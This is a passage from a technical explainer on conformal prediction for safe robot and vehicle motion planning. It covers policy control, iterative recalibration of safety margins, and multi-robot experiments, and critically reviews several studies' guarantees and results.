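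Engineers can create overlap by adding random noise to the commands, both when they record the data and when they deploy the new policy. With Gaussian noise, if the old and new policies' commands differ by one fifth of the noise's standard deviation at each of 50 steps, the effective number of cases is divided by about 7. A difference of one half divides it by more than 250,000. The noise must therefore be large compared with the changes the engineer wants to make, and that much noise may be unacceptable for steering or braking near people.

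### Choosing how far to depart from a safe policy

The weighted rule can return an infinite margin when the new policy differs too much from the old one. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, avoids this by adjusting the policy instead. It starts with a safe policy whose failure rate is within alpha and an optimised policy that may perform better but has unknown risk. It then uses data from the safe policy to determine how far the deployed policy may move towards the optimised one.

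The control setting is a cap b on the likelihood ratio. In situation x, the deployed policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

min(optimised policy's probability of a, b × safe policy's probability of a).

A very small b reproduces the safe policy, and a very large b reproduces the optimised one. For values in between, the cap limits the probability of actions that the optimised policy favours much more than the safe policy does.

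For example, a robot can either walk around a group of people or pass through a gap between them. The safe policy takes the gap 10% of the time and the optimised policy takes it 80% of the time. Suppose the robot comes too close to someone in 2% of detours and 20% of gap crossings. The failure rate is then 3.8% for the safe policy and 16.4% for the optimised one. With b = 1.6, the detour has an unnormalised probability of 0.2 and the gap has 0.16, so the robot takes the gap 44% of the time and fails in 10% of cases.

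The engineer doesn't know these failure rates, so the computer estimates the risk at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's recorded losses. It also adds a new case with the largest possible weight and loss, as in conformal risk control. If 1,000 safe runs matched the true rates exactly, this correction would lower the cap to about 1.46, and the robot would take the gap 42% of the time.

To carry out the capped policy, the robot can use rejection sampling. The computer draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability

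min(1, b × safe policy's probability / optimised policy's probability).

If it rejects the action, it draws again. At b = 1.46, it accepts every detour and about 18% of the proposed gap crossings, so it needs about three draws on average. When the cap is small, Prinster and colleagues recommend drawing from the safe policy instead, with a matching acceptance rule, because most draws from the optimised policy would be rejected.

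### Losses that rise and fall with the cap

Raising the cap does not always raise the risk. A slightly higher cap might make the robot stop in front of people more often, while a much higher one could let it pass before they arrive. To limit the selection bias from the earlier example with ten unsafe candidates, the computer tries the caps in increasing order and stops before the first one whose estimated risk exceeds alpha.

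This order of search does not by itself guarantee a risk of alpha, because the chosen cap still depends on the data. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

expected loss ≤ alpha + max(alpha, 1 − alpha) × s,

where s is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With alpha = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.109. The extra term can be large if the estimated risk stays close to alpha over a wide range of caps, since a single case may then move the cap a long way.

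The form of the cap helps keep this term small. Raising b by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, whatever the two policies are, so the engineer doesn't need to assume that the world responds smoothly to the setting. Prinster and colleagues do need that assumption for losses that depend directly on a setting, such as a confidence threshold.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. If the calibration data come from several earlier policies, computing these weights requires considering every possible order of the cases, which is too slow. The experiments instead treat the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so their results do not follow directly from the theorem.

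### Results on three tasks

The medical question-answering task tests the search rule for non-monotonic losses but does not involve a change of policy. The method removed claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers when their confidence scores were below a threshold. The loss was the fraction of remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this fraction if it removes true claims. For targets between 0.5% and 10%, the average loss stayed at or below its target. The method kept at least as many true claims as the two competing methods, and often many more.

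In the active learning task, an algorithm chose which records to label next for training a prediction model. It preferred records the model was uncertain about, and Prinster and colleagues designed an artificial constraint that these records violated more often. On data about robot arms, wing noise and medical spending, conformal policy control kept the violation rate within the 20% target while the model's error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without control.

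The third task used a small language model to design sequences in an artificial test problem based on biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible as training continued. Conformal policy control held this share near the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

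These experiments support the claim that data from a safe policy can regulate a bolder one from its first use, but they provide little evidence about the failure rates that matter for vehicles. A limit of 60% may be useful in molecule design, where the algorithm can discard an infeasible molecule, but a robot among people needs a far smaller alpha. With a largest weight of 4.2, as in the gap example, alpha = 0.001 would require about 4,200 recorded runs with no failures, because the added worst-case loss alone would use up the whole allowance.

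### What motion planning would need

Prinster and colleagues did not test their method on a vehicle or robot moving among people. There, it may be most practical to apply the method to a few high-level choices instead of every steering command. For example, at each crossing a planner could choose at random whether to yield, pass behind a pedestrian or pass in front, and an ordinary controller could carry out the choice. Each crossing would then be one case with one likelihood ratio instead of a product of ratios over 50 steps.

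The safe policy would have to make each of these choices at least occasionally, and the vehicle would have to record the probability of each. The loss should measure an outcome over the whole crossing, such as whether the vehicle ever came within half a metre of someone. That loss would reflect the combined effect of errors in the forecasts, the controller and people's reactions, so this approach wouldn't need a separate model of how each error reduces the clearance.

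The guarantee would limit the average failure rate, but it would not make any single manoeuvre safer. In the gap example, the robot meets its 10% target by taking the gap less often, and each crossing still fails 20% of the time. Safety engineers may find it hard to accept a vehicle that randomly takes a dangerous gap in a permitted share of cases. They could instead let the planner choose between wide and narrow margins, provided that even the narrowest margin is acceptable in every scene where the planner may use it.

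Prinster and colleagues also assume that a new policy changes neither the distribution of situations the system meets nor the risk of a given action in a given situation. A pedestrian may react to the vehicle without violating this assumption, because the recorded losses include the reaction. But a vehicle that accelerates after one crossing will arrive at the next one faster, which changes the situations it meets. The engineer would then have to treat the whole trip as one case, and the product of ratios would return.

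People can also change their habits over weeks. If pedestrians learn that the new vehicle usually yields, more of them may step out in front of it, and the same manoeuvre in the same scene will carry a different risk. The old runs have no data on that change, so an engineer can detect it only by collecting new data after deployment.

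## Can the margin and the policy be recalibrated in turn until they agree?

Data from an old policy can at best be used to estimate how people will respond to a new one. An engineer can instead deploy the new policy, measure the forecast errors under it, compute a new margin and let the planner produce the next policy. If the margin and policy converge as the engineer repeats this loop, the final margin is calibrated on errors from the same policy that uses it.

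### A margin that reproduces itself

Let r be the margin the planner uses, and q(r) the conformal margin the engineer measures under the resulting policy. A fixed point is a margin for which q(r) = r. In the earlier example of pedestrians who step back, the engineer measured a margin of 1.2 metres when the planner used none, and 0.4 metres when the planner used 1.2 metres. If q is linear between these two points, then q(r) = 1.2 − 2r/3, and the fixed point is 0.72 metres.

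An engineer who starts without a margin and always adopts the newest measurement as the margin gets 1.2, 0.4, 0.93, 0.58 and 0.82 metres. These values converge to 0.72 because changing r by one metre changes q by only two thirds of a metre, so each round cuts the distance to the fixed point by a third. If q changed by more than a metre for each metre of change in r, the distance would grow from round to round.

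Even this well-behaved loop uses margins that are too small along the way. With a margin of 0.4 metres, the vehicle would need 0.93 metres for 90% coverage, and with 0.58 metres it would need 0.82. The people it meets in those rounds are less protected than the engineer intended.

Recalibrating the margin and the policy in turn may never converge. Suppose people step back when the margin is below 0.8 metres and ignore the vehicle otherwise, so that recalibration gives q = 1.2 metres for margins below 0.8 and q = 0.4 metres for the rest. The margin then alternates between 1.2 and 0.4 metres forever, because no fixed point exists.

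A margin can, however, be safe without being a fixed point. It is wide enough for its own policy whenever q(r) is no larger than r, so 1.2 metres is safe in both examples, though wider than necessary. An engineer can stop at any round in which fresh data from the current policy give a q no larger than r, and keep r. With enough independent runs, this provides a calibration-conditional guarantee for that policy without assuming convergence. An undersized margin could pass one of many checks by luck, so the engineer has to divide the tolerated chance of error among the checks.

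The same circularity arises outside robotics. A traffic forecast that sends drivers to another road changes the traffic it forecasts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a theory of such forecasts in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Binny and Dixit adapt the theory to conformal margins in planning.

### When the loop converges

Binny and Dixit describe one round of the loop as a map from one distribution of trajectories to the next. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the trajectories of one distribution to obtain the other. Their convergence condition uses two constants:

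- L_CP is the most that the conformal margin can change per unit of distance between distributions.
- L_MPC is the most that the distribution can change per unit of change in the margin.

If L_CP × L_MPC is below 1, each round brings any two distributions closer together. The map is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from any starting distribution.

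A quantile can move much further than the average trajectory does, so L_CP can be large, although Binny and Dixit argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Suppose 90% of the forecast errors are 0.2 metres and the other 10% are two metres, because those pedestrians stop in the road. The 90th percentile of the errors is 0.2 metres. If another 1% of pedestrians stop, the average trajectory moves by only 1.8 centimetres, but the 90th percentile jumps to two metres. L_CP is then at least 100, and the theorem applies only if the loop is extremely insensitive to the margin. Errors often cluster like this when people choose between waiting and crossing.

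The theorem also assumes that the loop uses exact quantiles. With 250 calibration trajectories and alpha = 0.1, the true coverage of the measured margin varies by about two percentage points from one sample to the next, so the margin keeps changing slightly even at the fixed point.

To steady the loop, Binny and Dixit move only part of the way to each new measurement:

new margin = (1 − gamma) × old margin + gamma × measured margin,

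where gamma is now a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. In the example with the straight line, gamma = 0.5 gives margins of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.717 metres, which approach 0.72 without overshooting. Smoothing can even rescue a loop that would otherwise swing ever more widely around its fixed point. It can't help if a wider margin leads to errors that grow faster than the margin itself, for example because more people step out in front of a hesitant car. Each round then moves the margin further in the same direction, and smoothing only slows this down.

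### Two and three vehicles crossing paths

Binny and Dixit tested the loop with simulated vehicles that start on a circle and head for goals on roughly the opposite side, so their paths cross near the middle. All the vehicles use model predictive control and forecast each other's movements with a neural network. Only one vehicle uses a conformal margin in the two-vehicle setting, but all of them do in the three-vehicle setting, so each vehicle's margin affects the prediction errors used to set the others' margins.

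One-off calibration used 1,000 trajectories from planners without a margin. The iterative method also used 1,000, in four rounds of 250. A third version also retrained the neural network in each round. The table gives the results of 200 test runs per setting. A run counts as a success if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Setting | Method | Misses (%) | Collisions (%) | Success (%) | Time to goal (s) |
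|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses permitted | No margin | – | 43.0 | 57.0 | 6.1 |
| | One-off calibration | 0.30 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 7.6 |
| | Iterated calibration | 12.35 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 6.7 |
| | Iterated with retraining | 4.10 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 6.8 |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses permitted | No margin | – | 35.2 | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| | One-off calibration | 40.40 | 2.3 | 88.5 | 11.0 |
| | Iterated calibration | 11.03 | 1.0 | 87.5 | 13.3 |
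| | Iterated with retraining | 7.10 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 11.9 |

With two vehicles, the one-off margin was so wide that some runs ended in deadlock. Iteration brought the miss rate close to its permitted level and let the vehicle take a more direct path, but it was slightly less safe. There was one collision in 200 runs with iteration, or three with retraining, compared with none for the one-off margin.

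With three vehicles, iteration reduced the misses to 11.03%, slightly above the permitted 10%. It did not raise the success rate, and the vehicles took longer to reach their goals. Most of the benefit in this setting came from retraining the network, which reduced the misses to 7.10% and raised the success rate to 97%. Recalibration alone can only adjust the margin to allow for forecast errors, while retraining can reduce those errors by better predicting how the other vehicles will react.

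The results of individual rounds confirm that the policy can be unsafe before it reaches the fixed point. In the two-vehicle setting without retraining, the first margin eliminated collisions and missed only 0.20% of positions. The second round overcorrected for this excess caution, and misses rose to 16.6%, with 6.5% of runs ending in a collision. By the fourth round, the collision rate had fallen to 0.5%.

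With three vehicles and no retraining, the loop's miss rate met the target in the second round, at 9.78%, but then rose to 11.90% and 11.03%. The loop satisfied the stopping rule around the fourth round, but the margins began to change again when it was kept running. The swings were larger with less smoothing. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable in this setting and suggest that it may lie near the second round's margins. A stopping rule based on small changes between rounds can therefore end the loop when the margins are only temporarily steady.

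The safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where the margin and the policy agree. If the loop stops earlier, the last margin reflects errors measured under the previous policy, and the theorem does not bound the errors under the next one.

### A correction for every round

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in work first released in 2025 and published in June 2026, try to make every round safe, including those before convergence. They consider a vehicle that repeats one task many times. The planner computes a complete sequence of commands, which the vehicle carries out without replanning. Each round, or episode, is a batch of runs with one such policy, and the engineer updates the margin afterward. The nonconformity score is the largest forecast error at any step of a run.

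The method starts from a bound on how strongly people react. Suppose the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, could meet both the old and the new policy. The sensitivity bound beta (unrelated to the tolerance of that name in the first section) is a number for which

change in the pedestrian's position at any step ≤ beta × largest change in any command.

If the new policy changes each command by at most D, each score rises by at most beta × D. A margin of q + beta × D therefore covers the errors under the new policy whenever q covers those under the old one. This is robust conformal prediction in which the engineer calculates the allowance from the change in policy.

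The difficulty is that D depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer two ways around this. The exact way is to search for the smallest margin that is at least as large as its own requirement, which means running the planner for every candidate margin. The quicker way assumes that the planner's commands change by at most L_U for each unit of change in the margin. The product kappa = beta × L_U is the closed-loop gain, which bounds how much the scores can change per unit of change in the margin. The new margin r′ then only has to satisfy

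r′ ≥ q + kappa × |r′ − r|.

The smallest solution depends on whether the measured q is below or above the current margin r:

- If q ≤ r, the margin shrinks to r′ = (q + kappa × r)/(1 + kappa).
- If q > r, the margin expands to r′ = (q − kappa × r)/(1 − kappa).

Suppose the current margin r is 2 metres, the measured q is 1 metre and kappa is 0.2. The new margin is (1 + 0.4)/1.2, or about 1.17 metres. Shrinking the margin by 0.83 metres can raise the scores by at most 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 metres, and the new margin equals q plus this maximum increase. If r is 1 metre and q is 1.2 metres, the new margin is (1.2 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1.25 metres. This is slightly more than q because widening the margin may also cause new errors.

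For the pedestrians who step back, kappa is at least 2/3. If the current margin is 1.2 metres and the measured q is 0.4 metres, plain recalibration would set the next margin to 0.4 metres, which is too small. With kappa = 2/3, the shrinkage formula gives the fixed point, (0.4 + 0.8)/(5/3) = 0.72 metres.

### What the gain has to satisfy

The expansion formula works only if kappa is below 1. At 1 or above, each extra metre of margin could add a metre or more of error, so no amount of widening is certain to cover the error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume kappa is below 1 for both formulas, although the shrinkage formula satisfies its inequality for any kappa.

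Under these conditions, each new margin has a calibration-conditional guarantee. With a chosen confidence over the calibration runs, the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − alpha, provided the planner finds a solution. The planner's optimal cost also cannot rise when the margin shrinks, because every plan the old margin allowed remains available.

Convergence is a separate matter. If e is the distance between the margin and the fixed point, and h is the sampling error in q, they prove that

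new e ≤ (2 × kappa × e + |h|)/(1 − kappa).

The factor in front of e is below 1 only if kappa is below 1/3. The quadcopter experiment used kappa = 0.6, which makes the factor 3, so the convergence theorem does not cover that experiment.

The bound is overly pessimistic about the rule, however. Suppose the engineer can measure q exactly and starts above the fixed point. If q changes by at most kappa per unit of change in the margin, as the theorem assumes, the shrinkage formula always lands at or above the fixed point. Each round reduces the distance to at most 2 × kappa/(1 + kappa) of its previous value, which is below 1 for every kappa below 1. For kappa = 0.6, the distance falls by at least a quarter each time. The limit of 1/3 comes from allowing for a worst-case expansion in every round. The proof therefore doesn't cover the quadcopter at kappa = 0.6, but there is little reason to expect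 its margin to diverge.

### A fleeing pedestrian and a quadcopter

In the car study of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and also moves directly away from the car, faster as the car gets closer. This extra speed is 0.2 metres per second when the car is two metres away and 0.5 when it is one metre away. The predictor assumes a steady walk and does not account for the reaction. The target coverage is 90%, and each update uses 1,000 runs.

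With the robust rule, coverage stayed at or above its target as the margin shrank and settled. When the margin was calibrated only once, coverage of the prediction region fell to nearly zero. A naive rule that did not correct for the shift also lost coverage.

The collapse is so complete partly because of the simulation. Random noise typically moves this pedestrian less than two centimetres along each axis per step, so the pedestrian reacts to a closer car in almost the same way every time, and nearly all the errors exceed the old margin at once. In a real crowd, only some people would react, so an outdated margin would more often lose only part of its coverage.

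Lost coverage is also a poor measure of danger here, because this pedestrian always moves away from the car, so most misses increase the clearance. Coverage can therefore be near zero with very few safety violations. The study shows convincingly that an outdated margin loses its conformal guarantee, but it gives much less evidence about whether the car would have come too close to anyone. Pedestrians who freeze in front of the car or run across its path would be a harder test.

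The quadcopter study shows that the robust rule can operate in a system with many more dimensions. It can't show that correcting for the shift prevents collisions, because no collisions occurred under any rule, including those without the correction.

### A safe place to start

The first policy needs a margin before any data exist for that policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the engineer knows a safe margin, and suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the vehicle might use. This seems feasible for forecasts half a second ahead. Over longer periods, a margin that allows for everything a person could do soon blocks every route. For example, if a person is forecast to stand still but runs at five metres per second, the forecast could be off by ten metres after two seconds.

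A vehicle that starts by staying far away from everyone collects little information about close encounters. The method handles this by changing the policy gradually and adding extra margin for each change. How gradual the changes must be depends on the sensitivity bound.

### How strongly do people react?

An engineer who knew the equations of motion could calculate beta. Let T be the number of steps, and let each constant L be the most that one quantity at the next step can change per unit of change in another quantity now, where x is the vehicle's state, u its command and y the pedestrian's state. Then

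A = L_xu × (1 + L_xx + ... + L_xx^(T−1)),

beta = (L_yx × A + L_yu) × (1 + L_yy + ... + L_yy^(T−1)).

A bounds how much the commands affect the vehicle's path, and the second line bounds how much that path affects the pedestrian, including how early reactions lead to later ones.

Suppose the commands are velocities, each step lasts a tenth of a second, and moving the car or the pedestrian by one metre changes the pedestrian's velocity by at most one metre per second. Then L_xx is 1, L_xu is 0.1, L_yx is 0.1, L_yy is 1.1 and L_yu is zero. If every command may change by 0.1 metres per second, the extra margin is 3 centimetres for a plan of half a second, 1.15 metres for two seconds and 58 metres for five seconds, which is far more than any pedestrian could walk in that time. The margin grows exponentially with the length of the plan because the formula assumes that every reaction amplifies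 the next one as much as possible.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative and suggest estimating the constants instead. The engineer runs the planner with a range of margins, compares the resulting commands and trajectories, and takes the steepest slope between any two as the estimate. Under some conditions on the sampling, this gives an upper bound with a known confidence. The chance that the estimate is wrong adds to the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

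Estimating this for people is again circular, because someone has to drive with a small margin to learn how pedestrians respond to it, before the method has certified that margin. A simulator avoids the danger, but its slopes are only as realistic as its simulated pedestrians. In the first version of their paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found that kappa sometimes exceeded 1 in their simulation. They then estimated it during the run and treated it as a tuning parameter, which they describe as a departure from their theory.

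### Plans that switch sides

The quick version of the rule also requires the plan to change smoothly with the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that it does for convex problems with a unique, well-behaved solution, but obstacle avoidance is usually not convex. For example, a vehicle can pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans may hit the pedestrian.

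Suppose the gap on the left is just wide enough for a margin of 0.80 metres. At 0.81 metres the planner switches to the right, and some commands change by two metres per second, so L_U is at least 2/0.01 = 200. With a beta of 0.3, kappa is at least 60, which makes the expansion formula unusable and means the shrinkage formula barely changes the margin.

The exact search handles a switch of sides better because it uses the actual change in the commands. The switch would add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 metres to the required margin, whatever the slope. This protects people at the switch if beta is right and a plan with the larger margin exists. But the acceptable margins may then form several separate intervals, and bisection can miss the smallest acceptable margin. Pedestrians who switch between waiting and crossing cause a similar problem for beta, and no search over plans can solve it.

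### Hundreds of runs for each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use Vovk's cautious correction from the first section to guarantee coverage for the particular calibration set they drew. With 1,000 runs, alpha = 0.1 and a 5% tolerance for an unlucky calibration set, the margin is the 939th smallest score. At the same tolerance, the correction needs at least 150 runs per update to leave a usable level for alpha = 0.1, and nearly 15,000 for alpha = 0.01. An exact binomial calculation would need only 29 and 299 runs, respectively.

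The tolerance also applies to each update separately. Over ten updates at 5% each, the chance that all ten margins are valid could be as low as 50%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in all ten could set each tolerance to 0.5%, which would raise the minimum number of runs from 150 to 265 at alpha = 0.1.

The runs have to be independent repetitions of one task under an unchanged policy. A warehouse robot that crosses the same aisle all day may come close. A car in a city rarely meets the same crossing in the same state, and pedestrians' habits can change between runs. Since the method collects its data by deploying the policy, the failures in those runs are real. At alpha = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 runs may contain about 100 safety violations without contradicting the guarantee.

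### Running the loop before every move

A robot can avoid exposing people to these intermediate margins by running the whole loop in a simulator. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this within each planning step. The robot first plans as though its forecasts were exact. It then simulates how the crowd would react to that plan, starting from everyone's current position. It measures the forecast errors in the simulation and plans again with the resulting margins. It can repeat this several times before it moves. A penalty on changes to the plan makes the loop less likely to oscillate.

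The margins are specific to the people and positions in front of the robot, and grow when the robot and a person get close. The simulated people have randomly chosen goals and follow ORCA, the crowd model from the earlier experiments. Huang and colleagues report that, with suitable settings, the method runs fast enough for real-time use, producing a new plan every 1.25 or 0.25 seconds.

The guarantee again requires the loop to converge, meaning that the last plan causes the same human behaviour as the one before it. It also uses a union bound over people and time steps. With N people and a forecast of T steps, the probability of staying clear of everyone is at least 1 − alpha × N × T. In the main experiment alpha was 0.05, with ten people and five steps, so the bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing for the crowd as a whole. For each person taken separately, the probability of staying clear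 is at least 75%.

In 100 simulated crossings among ten people, the robot carried out five steps of each plan, and the average person stayed within the regions for the full forecast 93% of the time. Coverage was 85% with margins calibrated offline on crowds without a robot, and 89% to 91% with two versions of adaptive conformal inference. Calibrating on people who react to the robot therefore improved coverage, although even the offline margins gave coverage above the 75% bound.

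The higher coverage did not lead to more successful crossings. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 99 runs with offline margins and in 96 to 99 runs with the iterative method, depending on its settings. When the robot replanned at every step, it succeeded in 100 runs with offline margins and 97 with the iterative method. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the results provide no evidence that the interaction-aware margins made this robot safer.

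One round of simulation worked about as well as ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the robot's simulator and the people in the test both using ORCA, and expect real people to require more rounds. But more rounds would not correct a wrong model of behaviour, because the loop would still converge to a margin that fits the simulated crowd. The planner also sometimes finds no solution with the wider margins. The robot then continues with a stored plan, and the guarantee no longer holds once that plan is older than the forecast.

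### Teams of robots

The assumptions are easier to satisfy when engineers program every agent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, November 2026) extends the correction for policy changes to teams of cooperating robots. Each class of robot, such as drones or ground vehicles, has its own margin, and the robots compute the quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbours.

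Robots in one mission affect each other's errors, so each mission supplies only one score per class. If a class has five robots and the engineer allows one to exceed its margin, the score is the second largest of the five errors. The missions are then the independent cases, however strongly the robots within each mission depend on each other.

The new margins must satisfy the same kind of inequality as before, for all classes at once. Each must be at least the measured q plus kappa times the overall change in the margins. The inequality uses the overall change because a drone's margin can affect a ground vehicle's errors. Among the margins that satisfy the inequality, the method favours small ones close to the current ones. If no margins satisfy it, the team returns to its starting margins, which the engineer must already know to be safe.

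In a simulation of six drones carrying a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived kappa from the equations of the system, getting 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones. All the score changes they observed in paired simulations stayed below these bounds. After five updates with 500 missions each, the light drones' margin had fallen from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, while the heavy drones' margin had barely changed, at 1.48. Coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%.

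Two other tasks used 300 missions for each of ten updates. In one, drones and ground vehicles kept a formation while avoiding obstacles, with margins for errors in their acceleration models. The corrected margins kept mission coverage above 90% for both drones and ground vehicles. Without correcting for the shift, coverage fell below its target and fewer robots completed their missions without a collision. Margins that stayed fixed after the first calibration did considerably worse. This is better evidence of a safety benefit than the quadcopter study, because here the number of robots that collided differed between the rules.

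Cherenson and Panagou used a kappa of about 10 for the formation task, which slows the method down. With a single class, the shrinkage formula would move the margin only one eleventh of the way to the measured q at each update. After ten updates and 3,000 missions, nearly 39% of the original gap would remain. With a kappa of 1 or more, if the measured q of any class exceeds its current margin, no new margins can satisfy the inequality and the whole team goes back to the start.

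Cherenson and Panagou could derive kappa for the drones because they had equations for how each drone would respond to the others. They could also check it by replaying a mission with the same disturbances and different margins. A carmaker has no such equations for pedestrians, and it can't replay a pedestrian's first encounter with the car under a second policy, because the pedestrian will already have experienced the first one.
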